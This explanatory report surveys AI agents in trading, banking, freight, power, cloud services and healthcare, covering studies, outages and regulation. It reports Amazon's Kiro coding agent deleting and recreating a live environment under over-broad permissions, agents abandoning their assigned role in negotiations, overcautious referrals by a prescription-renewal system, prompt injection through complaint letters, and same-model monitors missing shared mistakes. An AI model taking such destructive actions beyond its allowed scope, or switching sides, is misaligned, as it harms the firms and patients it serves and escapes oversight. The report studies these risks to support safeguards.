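*Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the study reports no agreement, communication or intent. Brown has a point, especially where the programs have merely stopped trying large trades, but other investors lose money whatever the behaviour is called. Dou and colleagues argue that the lack of any agreement or intent is the legal difficulty, since competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and would find neither.

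The result does not transfer directly to language-model agents. The programs in the study learned by updating their tables over many rounds, whereas a language model usually stays the same from one trade to the next. The behaviour of an agent that keeps notes on past trades might change in a similar way, but the study did not test this. Bansal and colleagues cite separate two-agent experiments in which language models did collude.

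### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs that do not learn can also cause harm. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that oversee futures and share trading, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

On May 6, 2010, when markets were already nervous about European government debt, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), puts their value at over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program's rule was to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

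The rule treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first but soon began passing them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, 27,000 contracts of volume would justify selling another 2,430. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the program did respond to the rising volume by selling more.

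The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to passages of the report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Other programs that trade on price gaps between markets spread the fall to individual shares, and the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed.

Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit", and the official account supports him. The selling program followed its rule, and the high-frequency programs were limiting their own risk. The firms had not agreed to connect their programs, and the programs affected each other only through prices and volumes available to all of them.

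Purchasing agents could fall into the same pattern. Suppose several hospitals' agents treat a rise in saline orders at a supplier as a sign of a coming shortage and order extra. Each extra order strengthens the signal for the others, although no patient needs more saline. Pausing the supplier's order system, which all the agents share, could break the loop as the exchange's pause did.

Language-model agents act more slowly than trading programs. They often take seconds or longer over a step, which gives a person time to intervene if someone is watching and has the means to stop the agent. CommBank's 100 flights in two minutes would be extremely slow for a trading program, but a manager who reads a daily report would still learn of them too late to intervene. Diagnosis is harder with language models, because investigators in 2010 could trace the selling to a written rule, and an agent may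 have no such rule. Recovery may also be slower. Share prices rebounded the same afternoon, but someone has to arrange the return of a truckload of unwanted saline.

### Agents inside banks, and what regulators are asking

Most banks already use statistical models to score payments for fraud. A language-model agent can take on the slower work after an alert, such as collecting the account's history, comparing it with earlier cases and recommending what to do. It might also find the disputed charge in a complaint and draft a reply, or match incoming payments to invoices in the back office. These agents mostly use the bank's own systems, which are easier to restrict than a browser, but a customer's complaint letter can still contain a prompt injection.

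US regulators are still finding out how much freedom banks give such agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report of 13 October, says that the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have sent questions to banks of all sizes. According to unnamed people familiar with the inquiries, the regulators want to know:

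- what limits the bank places on its agents, and what keeps an agent from exceeding its authority
- how the bank monitors and approves the agents' actions
- whether it can trace and audit their decisions
- whether people remain involved in key decisions
- how it would shut an autonomous system down

The three agencies declined to comment, and they have not yet told banks what the answers should be. The Financial Stability Board's draft is more specific and includes human approval for large transactions. Supervisors in the euro zone are asking banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One of Reuters' sources said some firms still had significant gaps.

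The same regulators also have reason to want banks to adopt the technology, because a bank that relied only on human analysts would be slower than attackers who use AI. Reuters reports that UK supervisors are asking banks to use advanced AI to find weaknesses in their software and fix them faster. Attackers already have these tools. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

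Fraud detection is another argument for adopting agents, since an agent can examine every alert, while a human team may have time for only some. Westpac NZ also argues that when a payment system identifies agents, banks and merchants can spot fraud patterns more effectively and settle disputes faster. But Westpac NZ is promoting the product, and a better test would compare fraud losses on agent purchases with those on ordinary online purchases.

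CommBank reports that firms commonly use agents to monitor other agents, because monitoring agents cover more activity and find problems sooner than people do. It adds that firms rarely rely on this alone. That is sensible, because a monitoring agent built on the same model as the agent it monitors may miss the same mistakes.

When a bank starts using a fraud agent, the actions the agent can take matter more than the number of alerts it reads. If the agent wrongly holds a payment, the customer may miss a rent deadline, but staff can release the money an hour later. The bank may never recover a payment that the agent wrongly releases to a fraudster. The bank could therefore let the agent hold payments by itself, give customers a quick way to reach a person, and have staff decide whether to release suspicious payments.

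## Agents in freight, power, telecoms and cloud services

Freight companies let agents quote, negotiate and book with outside firms, often by telephone. Mistakes in freight often come to light only after a truck has moved, whereas a bank can release a wrongly held payment within the hour. Power companies have stronger reasons for caution, and official guidance is to keep language models out of safety decisions about their equipment. In cloud computing, programs routinely change live systems without waiting for a person to approve the change. Amazon's cloud service had two much-discussed interruptions in late 2025. No language model played a part in the larger one, and Amazon denies that AI caused the other.

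### Quotes, bookings and missed pickups

A company with goods to send often hires a freight broker, which finds a carrier with a truck and keeps part of the price. Brokers spend much of their day on short exchanges about rates, pickup times and truck locations. Because many carriers are small firms, these exchanges happen by telephone, text and email, and a broker's AI agents have to use the same channels.

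C.H. Robinson, a US broker that arranges 37 million loads a year, uses two AI agents to deal with missed pickups. The problem is worst when one truck collects goods from up to 20 shippers, because a failed stop can delay all the others. In January, C.H. Robinson (2026) said that one agent phones the carrier to find out what happened and the other decides what to do next. They can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at once. The company says the agents now handle 95% of the checks on missed pickups, which saves more than 350 hours of work a day, and that trucks make 42% fewer unnecessary return trips. It does not report how many of the decisions a person approves.

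Other agents at the company handle most stages of a shipment. In March, C.H. Robinson (2026) reported that its agents quoted prices in 32 seconds, processed orders in 90 seconds and automated appointments at 42,000 locations. By October it had added agents for international freight, where quotes had taken days, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026). Its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, told Fortune (2026) that agents now do tracking, scheduling and quoting that once took hundreds of people.

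C.H. Robinson reported these figures about its own product, and some need careful interpretation. It counted more than 30 agents in January and "hundreds" in March, an increase that probably reflects how it counts agents more than how fast it builds them. It also found a 7% improvement in on-time pickups for truckload shipments whose orders and appointments went through agents. The agents may have caused the improvement, or they may have been given easier shipments.

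The agents also pass data to each other. S&P Global (2025) quotes the company's technology chief as saying that one agent collected 318,000 tracking updates in September 2025 from a single type of phone call. A second agent enters the updates into the company's platform, which uses them to predict arrival times. If the first agent mishears "Thursday" as "Tuesday", the second will record the wrong day, and every person or program that reads the record, possibly including the invented hospital's purchasing agent, will plan for the wrong day.

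Smaller brokers buy similar agents from vendors. One vendor, HappyRobot, says its customer Circle Logistics books 18% of its freight with no human involvement. According to FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'*, an agent from another vendor, Chain, collects carriers' offers, vets the carriers, negotiates within a price range the broker has set, and books the load. It passes anything outside the range to an employee. Brokers generally keep people involved with valuable or hazardous freight.

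Carriers may not know that an AI agent is writing to them. Chain's agent writes emails and texts in the style of the broker's staff, and the company's revenue chief told FreightWaves that carriers "generally think they're dealing with the broker they've always dealt with".

### When both ends of the telephone line are agents

Some brokers also use agents to handle phone calls. The EIN Presswire press release *Fura Becomes the World's First AI-Powered Roll-Up Broker with Ten8.ai Agents* (2026) describes voice agents that answer and make calls for the broker Fura, negotiate rates and call drivers to check where they are.

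Carriers can now also buy agents to handle their side of these calls. *What Is Automated Broker Calling?* (Paiziev, 2026), a guide on the website of the vendor Numeo, describes software that phones brokers and negotiates for the carrier. *Why the next generation of freight software will act, not just advise*, an article that reads much like promotion, describes similar work at Hey Bubba, a dispatch firm that serves more than 2,000 fleets. Truckstop.com's assistant for drivers is more limited. It finds loads, comments on rates and connects the driver to the broker, but it books a load only when the driver tells it to, according to FreightWaves' *Truckstop.com launches industry’s first voice-native carrier assistant*.

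A carrier's agent that phones a broker may therefore reach the broker's agent, even if neither company planned it, and neither agent can tell from the phone number that the other is an AI. The agents could exchange a price through an API in a fraction of a second. By phone, they have to convert it into speech and back into text without error, and each has to infer from the sound when the other has finished speaking.

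Most evidence about such calls comes from experiments. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) tested three voice systems, Pipecat, LiveKit and GPT-Live, on calls in which a test program played the carrier's lines. In one scenario the carrier corrects itself, saying in Spanish "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". Each system replied to this line 13 times.

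| System | Transcripts that included "five hundred" | Replies that revealed the amount understood | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 2 of 13 | 8 | 1 |
| LiveKit | 4 of 13 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-Live | 13 of 13 | 7 | 7 |

With Pipecat and LiveKit, the correction was already missing from most of the transcripts that reached the language model, so a more capable model would still have negotiated from the wrong number.

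GPT-Live heard the price best but had the most trouble with turn-taking. Its voice and the carrier's overlapped 26 times, in 20 of its 77 calls. In 22 of those overlaps, the agent had paused partway through a reply. The test program treated two seconds of silence as the end of the turn and played the carrier's next line just as the agent resumed. A human dispatcher would probably have stopped and let the agent finish. Two agents with similar silence rules could interrupt each other in the same way. Waiting longer before each reply reduces interruptions but slows the whole call.

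Two agents can also go wrong when all their messages arrive intact. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, had customers' and sellers' agents negotiate in writing over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, and also tested agents in a medical consultation. Sometimes an agent, usually the customer's, dropped its role and began to talk like the other side. In one hotel negotiation, the customer's agent started proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel. The hotel's agent accepted one, whereas a person booking a room would have questioned the role reversal.

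How often this happened ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of deal. Models that reason at length before answering did it in 32.8% of conversations on average, only slightly less than the 37.7% for other models. It typically began after seven or more turns. These percentages cover only conversations that ended in a deal, as 93% did, so a hospital that counted completed purchases would notice nothing wrong. (GPT-4o judged the transcripts, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time on a sample of 150.)

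Telling the agent that it represented only the customer helped but did not solve the problem. Requiring structured replies at certain points lowered the rate to 9%. The models date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5, one of the newest, had the lowest average rate among the models that reason at length, so current models may well have lower rates.

The practical answer for a freight company is to treat a price agreed by voice as provisional until both sides have confirmed it in writing, with the amount in its own field. Numeo appears wary of telephone negotiation. Its paper *The Carrier's Guide to AI Agents in Freight* says that the company keeps negotiation in email, where a dispatcher can review and edit each message before it is sent.

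### The beer game and the bullwhip effect

Agents that reorder stock can cause problems even if every order is clear and understood correctly. Orders in a supply chain tend to vary more at each stage further from the final customer, a pattern economists call the bullwhip effect. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) traces it to the common habit of ordering a little extra to be safe.

A hypothetical saline supply chain shows how quickly the extra orders add up. Each stage keeps enough stock to cover two weeks of orders at the latest rate, and deliveries arrive immediately. The wards use 100 cases a week until their use rises to 110 and stays there.

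| Invented example | Normal week | Use rises | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards use | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Hospital orders | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Supplier orders | 100 | 190 | 70 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 370 | 0 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 910 | 0 |

The hospital needs 110 cases to replace what the wards used and another 20 to raise its stock from 200 to 220, so it orders 130. The supplier can't see what the wards use. It sees only that orders have risen by 30%, so it replaces the 130 cases and adds 60 more to its own stock. Although each stage follows a rule that most managers would find reasonable, a 10% rise in use becomes a ninefold rise in production at the factory, which is then idle for a week.

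The beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, lets people experience this. Four players run one stage each, from the factory through the distributor and wholesaler to the retailer. Each week, a player chooses only how much to order from the next stage up. Unsold stock and unfilled orders both cost money. Shipments take about two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk. Many players forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, and order it again.

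Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with language-model agents. They ran 30 games of 25 weeks for each model and compared the total costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. The last column below shows how average cost changed when each agent also had a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed.

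| Model | Average cost | Worst game | Standard deviation as share of average | Effect of a budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% | 25% lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% | 41% lower |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% | 3% lower |

Without any special help, GPT-5 mini incurred costs a third lower than the student teams did, and Qwen-3 4B's were about three-quarters lower. An older model, GPT-4o mini, had incurred roughly twice the students' costs. With budget limits and better information, the best setup incurred costs 80% lower than the students' costs.

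The reported savings imply that an average student team had costs of roughly 6,000 to 7,000. GPT-5 mini therefore did better than the students on average, but in its worst game it did worse than a typical student team. Its results varied this much even though customer demand was identical in every game. A hospital that tested the agents once and got a good result would not see how badly they can perform.

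Long and colleagues give this second kind of instability its own name, the agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip compares orders from week to week within one game:

```
bullwhip ratio = variance of a stage's orders
                 ÷ variance of the orders it receives
```

A ratio above 1 means that the stage has made the swings larger. For the agent bullwhip, the researchers instead measure the variance across repeated games. For example, they compare the spread of the wholesaler's week 15 orders across the 30 games with the spread of the retailer's orders in the same week. The retailer's orders hardly differed from game to game. The differences grew at each stage above the retailer and also over time, because an unusual order in week 3 leaves an agent with an unusual amount of stock in week 5.

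The spread remained when the researchers asked the model for 10 or 100 answers for every order and took the most common one. They conclude that the model's approach to ordering is at fault: it overreacts to unfilled orders and overlooks stock on the way, and it mostly makes the same misjudgement each time it is asked.

Limiting orders with a budget worked better. This stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing an enormous order, which would do the most damage upstream. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week also cut costs, by 7% to 38%. But the newer models did worse with five weeks of sales history and an analysis of its volatility than with the current figure alone.

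Training the agents to lower the whole chain's costs improved reliability most. That would be difficult outside a simulation, where the four stages usually belong to different companies and none of them knows the others' costs. A hospital can still cap its agent's orders and tell its supplier how much saline the wards actually used. It should also ask how the agent compares with its present stock software, since a student who has never run a warehouse is an easier opponent. (Long and colleagues answer part of this objection by citing earlier studies in which experienced managers played about as well as students.)

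Qwen-3 4B, a very small model by current standards, easily beat GPT-5 mini. General reputation is a poor guide to choosing a model for this task. A buyer would do better to test the candidate models many times on its own ordering history and compare their worst results.

### Power and telecoms: where agents advise and where they act

A power company runs office systems that bill customers, plan repairs and order parts. It also runs operational technology (OT), the equipment and software that control physical things such as valves, turbines and circuit breakers. A mistake in the billing system produces a wrong bill, but a mistake in OT can injure someone.

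On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers language models, agents and older kinds of machine learning, and sorts their uses by how close they are to the machinery.

| Level | What is there | How operators use AI, or might |
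|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | As a source of data for AI elsewhere |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models spot faults, balance loads or hold a machine in a safe state |
| 2–3 | Control-room and site-wide systems | Models warn of failing equipment, predict maintenance and recommend actions to operators |
| 4–5 | Office and business networks | Agents and language models improve workflows and analyse data, some of it exported from the equipment |

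The models that act directly on machinery, at level 1, are mostly small programs trained for one purpose. AI in the control room is mainly used for advice, while language models are typically used in the office. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show how many control rooms have adopted any of them.

On safety the guidance is unusually blunt. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information. Timing is another difficulty. Some equipment needs a response faster than an AI system can reliably provide one, and a person may also be too slow. CISA warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. It therefore recommends several limits:

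- Operators should keep a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment.
- The equipment's network should send data out to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no permanent connection back in.
- Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control.
- Contracts with equipment vendors should let the operator switch AI features off.

The fallback depends on people who still know how to run the plant by hand. CISA notes that staff who rely on AI may lose those skills, and that false alarms can make them less attentive.

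Suppose an agent on an office network reads temperature data exported from a generator, concludes that a bearing is wearing out, and drafts a repair order. If an engineer checks the draft against the vibration readings, the agent has only given advice. But if the agent can add the repair directly to the schedule, a crew following that schedule may take a healthy generator out of service, even though the agent has no access to the controls. A power company should therefore ask what people and machines will do with an agent's output, as well as which network the agent runs on.

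The same test is useful in telecoms, where a network operations centre watches thousands of devices and a single broken cable can set off hundreds of alarms. An agent that groups the alarms, suggests a cause and drafts a repair ticket is advising the engineer on duty, while one with permission to change the settings of routers, the devices that direct traffic, is acting on live service. Much of CISA's advice on physical safety does not apply directly, because changing these settings does not move physical equipment such as valves. But a bad setting can cut off callers within seconds, as well as the engineers who need the network to correct it.

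### How two programs emptied an address record at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other firms. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted customers for about fourteen and a half hours. The fault arose from an interaction between copies of an ordinary program with fixed rules, and no language model was involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the fault in detail.

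DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a computer first looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which supplies the numerical addresses of its machines. Those addresses change constantly as AWS adds machines and removes broken ones, so two kinds of program keep the records up to date. A Planner writes plans listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, carry out the plans. There are three so that the work can continue if one fails.

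1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan in force. It was, so the Enactor began updating the records.
2. This Enactor then ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile the Planner kept producing newer plans.
3. A faster Enactor took one of the newest plans, applied it everywhere and started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than the one just applied.
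4. At about the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
5. The fast Enactor's clean-up found the old plan and deleted it. Because that plan was now in use, all the addresses in the record disappeared.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, new connections to DynamoDB in the region failed because the record was empty. The deletion had also prevented all the Enactors from applying another plan, so the spare copies could not fix the problem. Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m.

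Most of the disruption came after that repair. The system that manages AWS's rented servers had lost contact with many of its machines while the database was down. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually cleared the queue by holding back new work and restarting parts of the system. Later, delays in setting up network connections caused automatic health checks to fail on machines that were working properly. The checks repeatedly removed these machines from service and put them back until engineers turned off part of the automation at 9:36 a.m.

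Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* notes that automation both caused the outage and made recovery harder, and asks what will happen when AI agents amplify problems in a similar way. The comparison is only partly fair, because investigators could trace the outage, like the Flash Crash, to a written rule, and an agent may not have one. But the same fault can occur whenever a program reads a record and later acts as if the record hasn't changed.

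Agents are likely to do this more often, because they take longer between reading and acting. Suppose the invented hospital's purchasing agent reads at 9:00 that only 30 cases of saline are left, then spends two minutes comparing prices. At 9:01 a buyer notices the same shortage and orders 100 cases, and at 9:02 the agent orders another 100. Each order is sensible given what the buyer or agent had read. The usual protection is to give the stock record a version number that changes with every update, including a new order. The agent has to send the version number it read along with its order, and the hospital's system refuses the order if that number has changed.

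AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when health checks fail. Like the budget in the beer game, this limit restricts the harm one bad decision can do without improving the program's decisions.

### The dispute over Amazon's coding agent

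Two months later AWS had another interruption, this time involving an AI agent. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system in mid-December, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the newspaper's account came from four people familiar with the matter, and the 13-hour interruption mainly affected China. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI tools, which Amazon says did not affect a customer-facing service.

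Amazon rejects the newspaper's conclusion. In a statement to CRN for *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, it called the event brief and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It has also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, arguing that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI caused outage on humans* accepts that a person could have made the error but says an AI agent made it in this case.

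The two sides disagree more about what to call the events than about what happened. The Financial Times's text, reposted under the title *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reports that, according to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same access. In both incidents the engineers did not need a second person's approval, although they normally would. Amazon similarly says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer in December had "broader permissions than expected".

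Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion, whether a person or an AI proposed it. But its distinction between an access problem and an autonomy problem is hard to maintain, because an agent's autonomy consists largely of what its permissions allow and which approvals it can skip. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon did not release its internal review, so outsiders cannot tell whether Kiro asked before deleting anything or what the engineer saw if it did. TechRadar also reports that Amazon has since introduced "numerous safeguards".

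An organisation can give a coding agent its own account, separate from the engineer's, with no permission to delete live systems. The agent would then have to ask for a deletion, and the request could go to a second person. A separate account also makes the logs easier to read. CISA recommends the same for operational technology, where an investigator may need to know whether a person or an AI system changed a setting.

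## Agents in hospitals, insurance and prescribing

The same model could draft a discharge letter and renew a prescription. The most important question, as with a power company's repair orders, is whether someone qualified reads the output before it takes effect. If an agent sends a wrong dose straight to a pharmacy, the patient may be the first person to notice the error.

| Work | What the agent can change | Interface | Who is on the other side | What a person approves |
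|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and records | Appointments, clinical notes, billing codes | The hospital's record system, telephone | Patients and staff | Usually the note, often not the booking |
| Insurance | Whether the insurer agrees to pay | The insurer's API, website or fax line | The insurer's staff or software | It varies; some insurers have a clinician confirm refusals |
| Clinical decisions | Prescriptions, tests, referrals | The record system and pharmacy networks | Pharmacists, laboratories, other clinics | Usually each order, though some trials plan to drop this |

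The division between drafts and actions is less clear than in the table. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* describes the fast spread of "ambient scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. The doctor can correct the note before signing it, so it is a draft. But insurers and regulators worry that scribes inflate bills by recording more diagnoses and more complex care. A doctor who checks a note for medical accuracy may have no reason to remove a correct extra diagnosis, even if it raises the bill.

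Each scheduling change an agent makes looks too small to review. Moving a routine check-up by a week has little effect, but moving a blood test that a patient needs before chemotherapy may delay the treatment too.

### A prior authorisation request, step by step

Many US insurers pay for certain treatments only if they have approved them beforehand, a process called prior authorisation. The hospital has to show that the patient meets the insurer's conditions. Hospitals and insurers both have reasons to automate this work, and private Medicare plans already use AI for it, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

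The newer data standard for these requests is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which the major record systems support. FHIR divides a medical record into small labelled units called resources, such as a patient, a laboratory result or an order. An invented order for a knee scan might look like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "ServiceRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
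  "code": { "text": "MRI of left knee" },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/4471" },
  "reasonCode": [
    { "text": "Pain after six weeks of physiotherapy" }
  ]
}
```

X12 278, an older format built from short coded segments, is the official US standard for electronic prior authorisation requests and replies. But TechTarget reports that the government will not take action against insurers whose new APIs use only FHIR. Insurers may also combine the two, so a hospital's agent may have to handle both for some time.

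CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, recommends three FHIR guides that cover most of the process. With an agent at the hospital and an automated system at the insurer, the knee scan would go roughly like this:

1. Checking the requirement. The hospital's software sends the planned order to the insurer and learns whether it needs approval. The guide for this step is Coverage Requirements Discovery.
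2. Assembling evidence. The insurer's system returns a questionnaire, which might ask whether the patient has tried six weeks of physiotherapy. The agent searches the record and fills in the answers. Documentation Templates and Rules covers this exchange.
3. Sending the request. The agent submits the form and supporting records under the third guide, Prior Authorization Support. A member of staff may read them first.
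4. Assessment. The insurer's system compares the evidence with its coverage rules. It can approve the scan, ask for more or recommend a refusal, which a clinician may have to confirm.
5. Appeal. If the insurer refuses, the agent can draft an appeal from the stated reason and the patient's record.

Suppose the patient had her physiotherapy at another clinic, and the only proof is a scanned letter that the agent fails to find. The agent answers "no" to the physiotherapy question, and the insurer's system correctly applies its rule and refuses the request. The form is complete, and nothing on it shows that the agent's search was poor. A clerk who knew the patient might have telephoned the other clinic.

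A federal rule now sets deadlines for the decisions and the technology. CMS (2024) gave the insurers it covers, including private Medicare plans and Medicaid, until January 2027 to offer the FHIR APIs, though the exact date varies by type of insurer. CMS still listed January 2027 in September 2026. Other duties began in January 2026. According to Health Samurai's *CMS-0057-F*, insurers must make ordinary decisions within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours, and must give a specific reason for a refusal. These duties don't cover drugs, though a proposed rule would add them by October 2027, according to CapMinds' *CMS-0057-F*.

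The requirement that insurers give a specific reason for a denial helps patients and makes appeals easier to automate, because an agent can search the record for what the insurer found missing.

### Faster decisions, or more refusals and appeals

Automation could lengthen the whole process even if it shortens each step. For example, an insurer might refuse 200 of the 1,000 requests a hospital sends each month. The hospital's staff have time to appeal only 20, and the insurer's doctors can review 60. The hospital then buys an agent that drafts an appeal in minutes, and it appeals all 200. After six months, 840 appeals are waiting, and at 60 reviews a month a new one would wait 14 months.

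The extra appeals may be worthwhile. If half of the refusals were wrong, the hospital used to contest perhaps ten of the 100 wrong ones each month and now contests all of them. The insurer could clear the queue by letting software decide appeals too, but a system built on the same model might repeat the original mistake.

Figures are scarce, and none isolates the effect of agents on both sides. Prior authorisation refusals at CommonSpirit Health, a US hospital group, rose 7% in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*. The refusals covered treatment with a list price of $3 billion. More automation at the insurers could explain the rise, but so could more requests or stricter rules.

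The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is a trial in Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It introduces prior authorisation for selected services in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required it. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the start date as 1 January 2026, with the first reviews for services from 15 January. The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

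Private companies assess the requests, each with its own algorithm. Bloomberg Government reports in *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* that, according to CMS, licensed clinicians finalise every refusal. Neither CMS nor an executive at Humata, one of the companies, would explain how Humata's algorithm works. A lobbyist told the outlet that separate algorithms could produce different results for similar patients in different states.

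The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which critics say rewards refusals. According to the vendor Kaizen Automation, CMS replies that payments also depend on appeal rates, speed and surveys of doctors and hospitals. But the law firm DLA Piper points out that a provider can appeal only after it has performed the service and submitted a claim. This makes appeal rates a weak check, because a hospital that cannot risk going unpaid will cancel the treatment and never appeal the refusal.

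DLA Piper also notes that earlier Medicare auditors, whose fees depended on what they recovered, issued denials that led to a large backlog of appeals. They did this without language models, so how an insurer pays its reviewers may matter more than whether they use AI, although AI lets them act on the same incentive on more claims.

BHM's *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* summarises data that hospitals gave to Congress, which indicate much longer waits for approval. The hospitals have an interest in the outcome, and some delay was inevitable where no approval had been needed before. A fair test of the AI would compare it with human reviewers applying the same requirement.

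The financial effect may also be small at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that few patients use the selected services and that skin substitutes for wounds account for most of the spending. Spending on skin substitutes has grown largely because prices rose, and prior authorisation doesn't lower prices. Senate Democrats have invoked a procedure that could lead to WISeR's repeal.

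### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than most states in planning for an AI agent to act without a doctor. Its regulators can waive parts of state law for companies that want to test AI, and in January 2026 they announced a trial with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

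The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs for which Doctronic's AI system may renew prescriptions, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinner apixaban. Each renewal may last 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the state has since removed some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

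A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal; otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor.

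The agreement reduces the doctor's part in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Origo, reports that a doctor still had to approve every renewal in October 2026.

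In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information first, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Reviewers thought 31% of the system's referrals to a doctor were too cautious.

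At these rates, the system recommends 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor accepts about 655 and questions 65, and the second doctor also objects to about 22 of those 65. In phase three, all 720 would go to the pharmacy, and a 10% sample would on average include about two of the 22.

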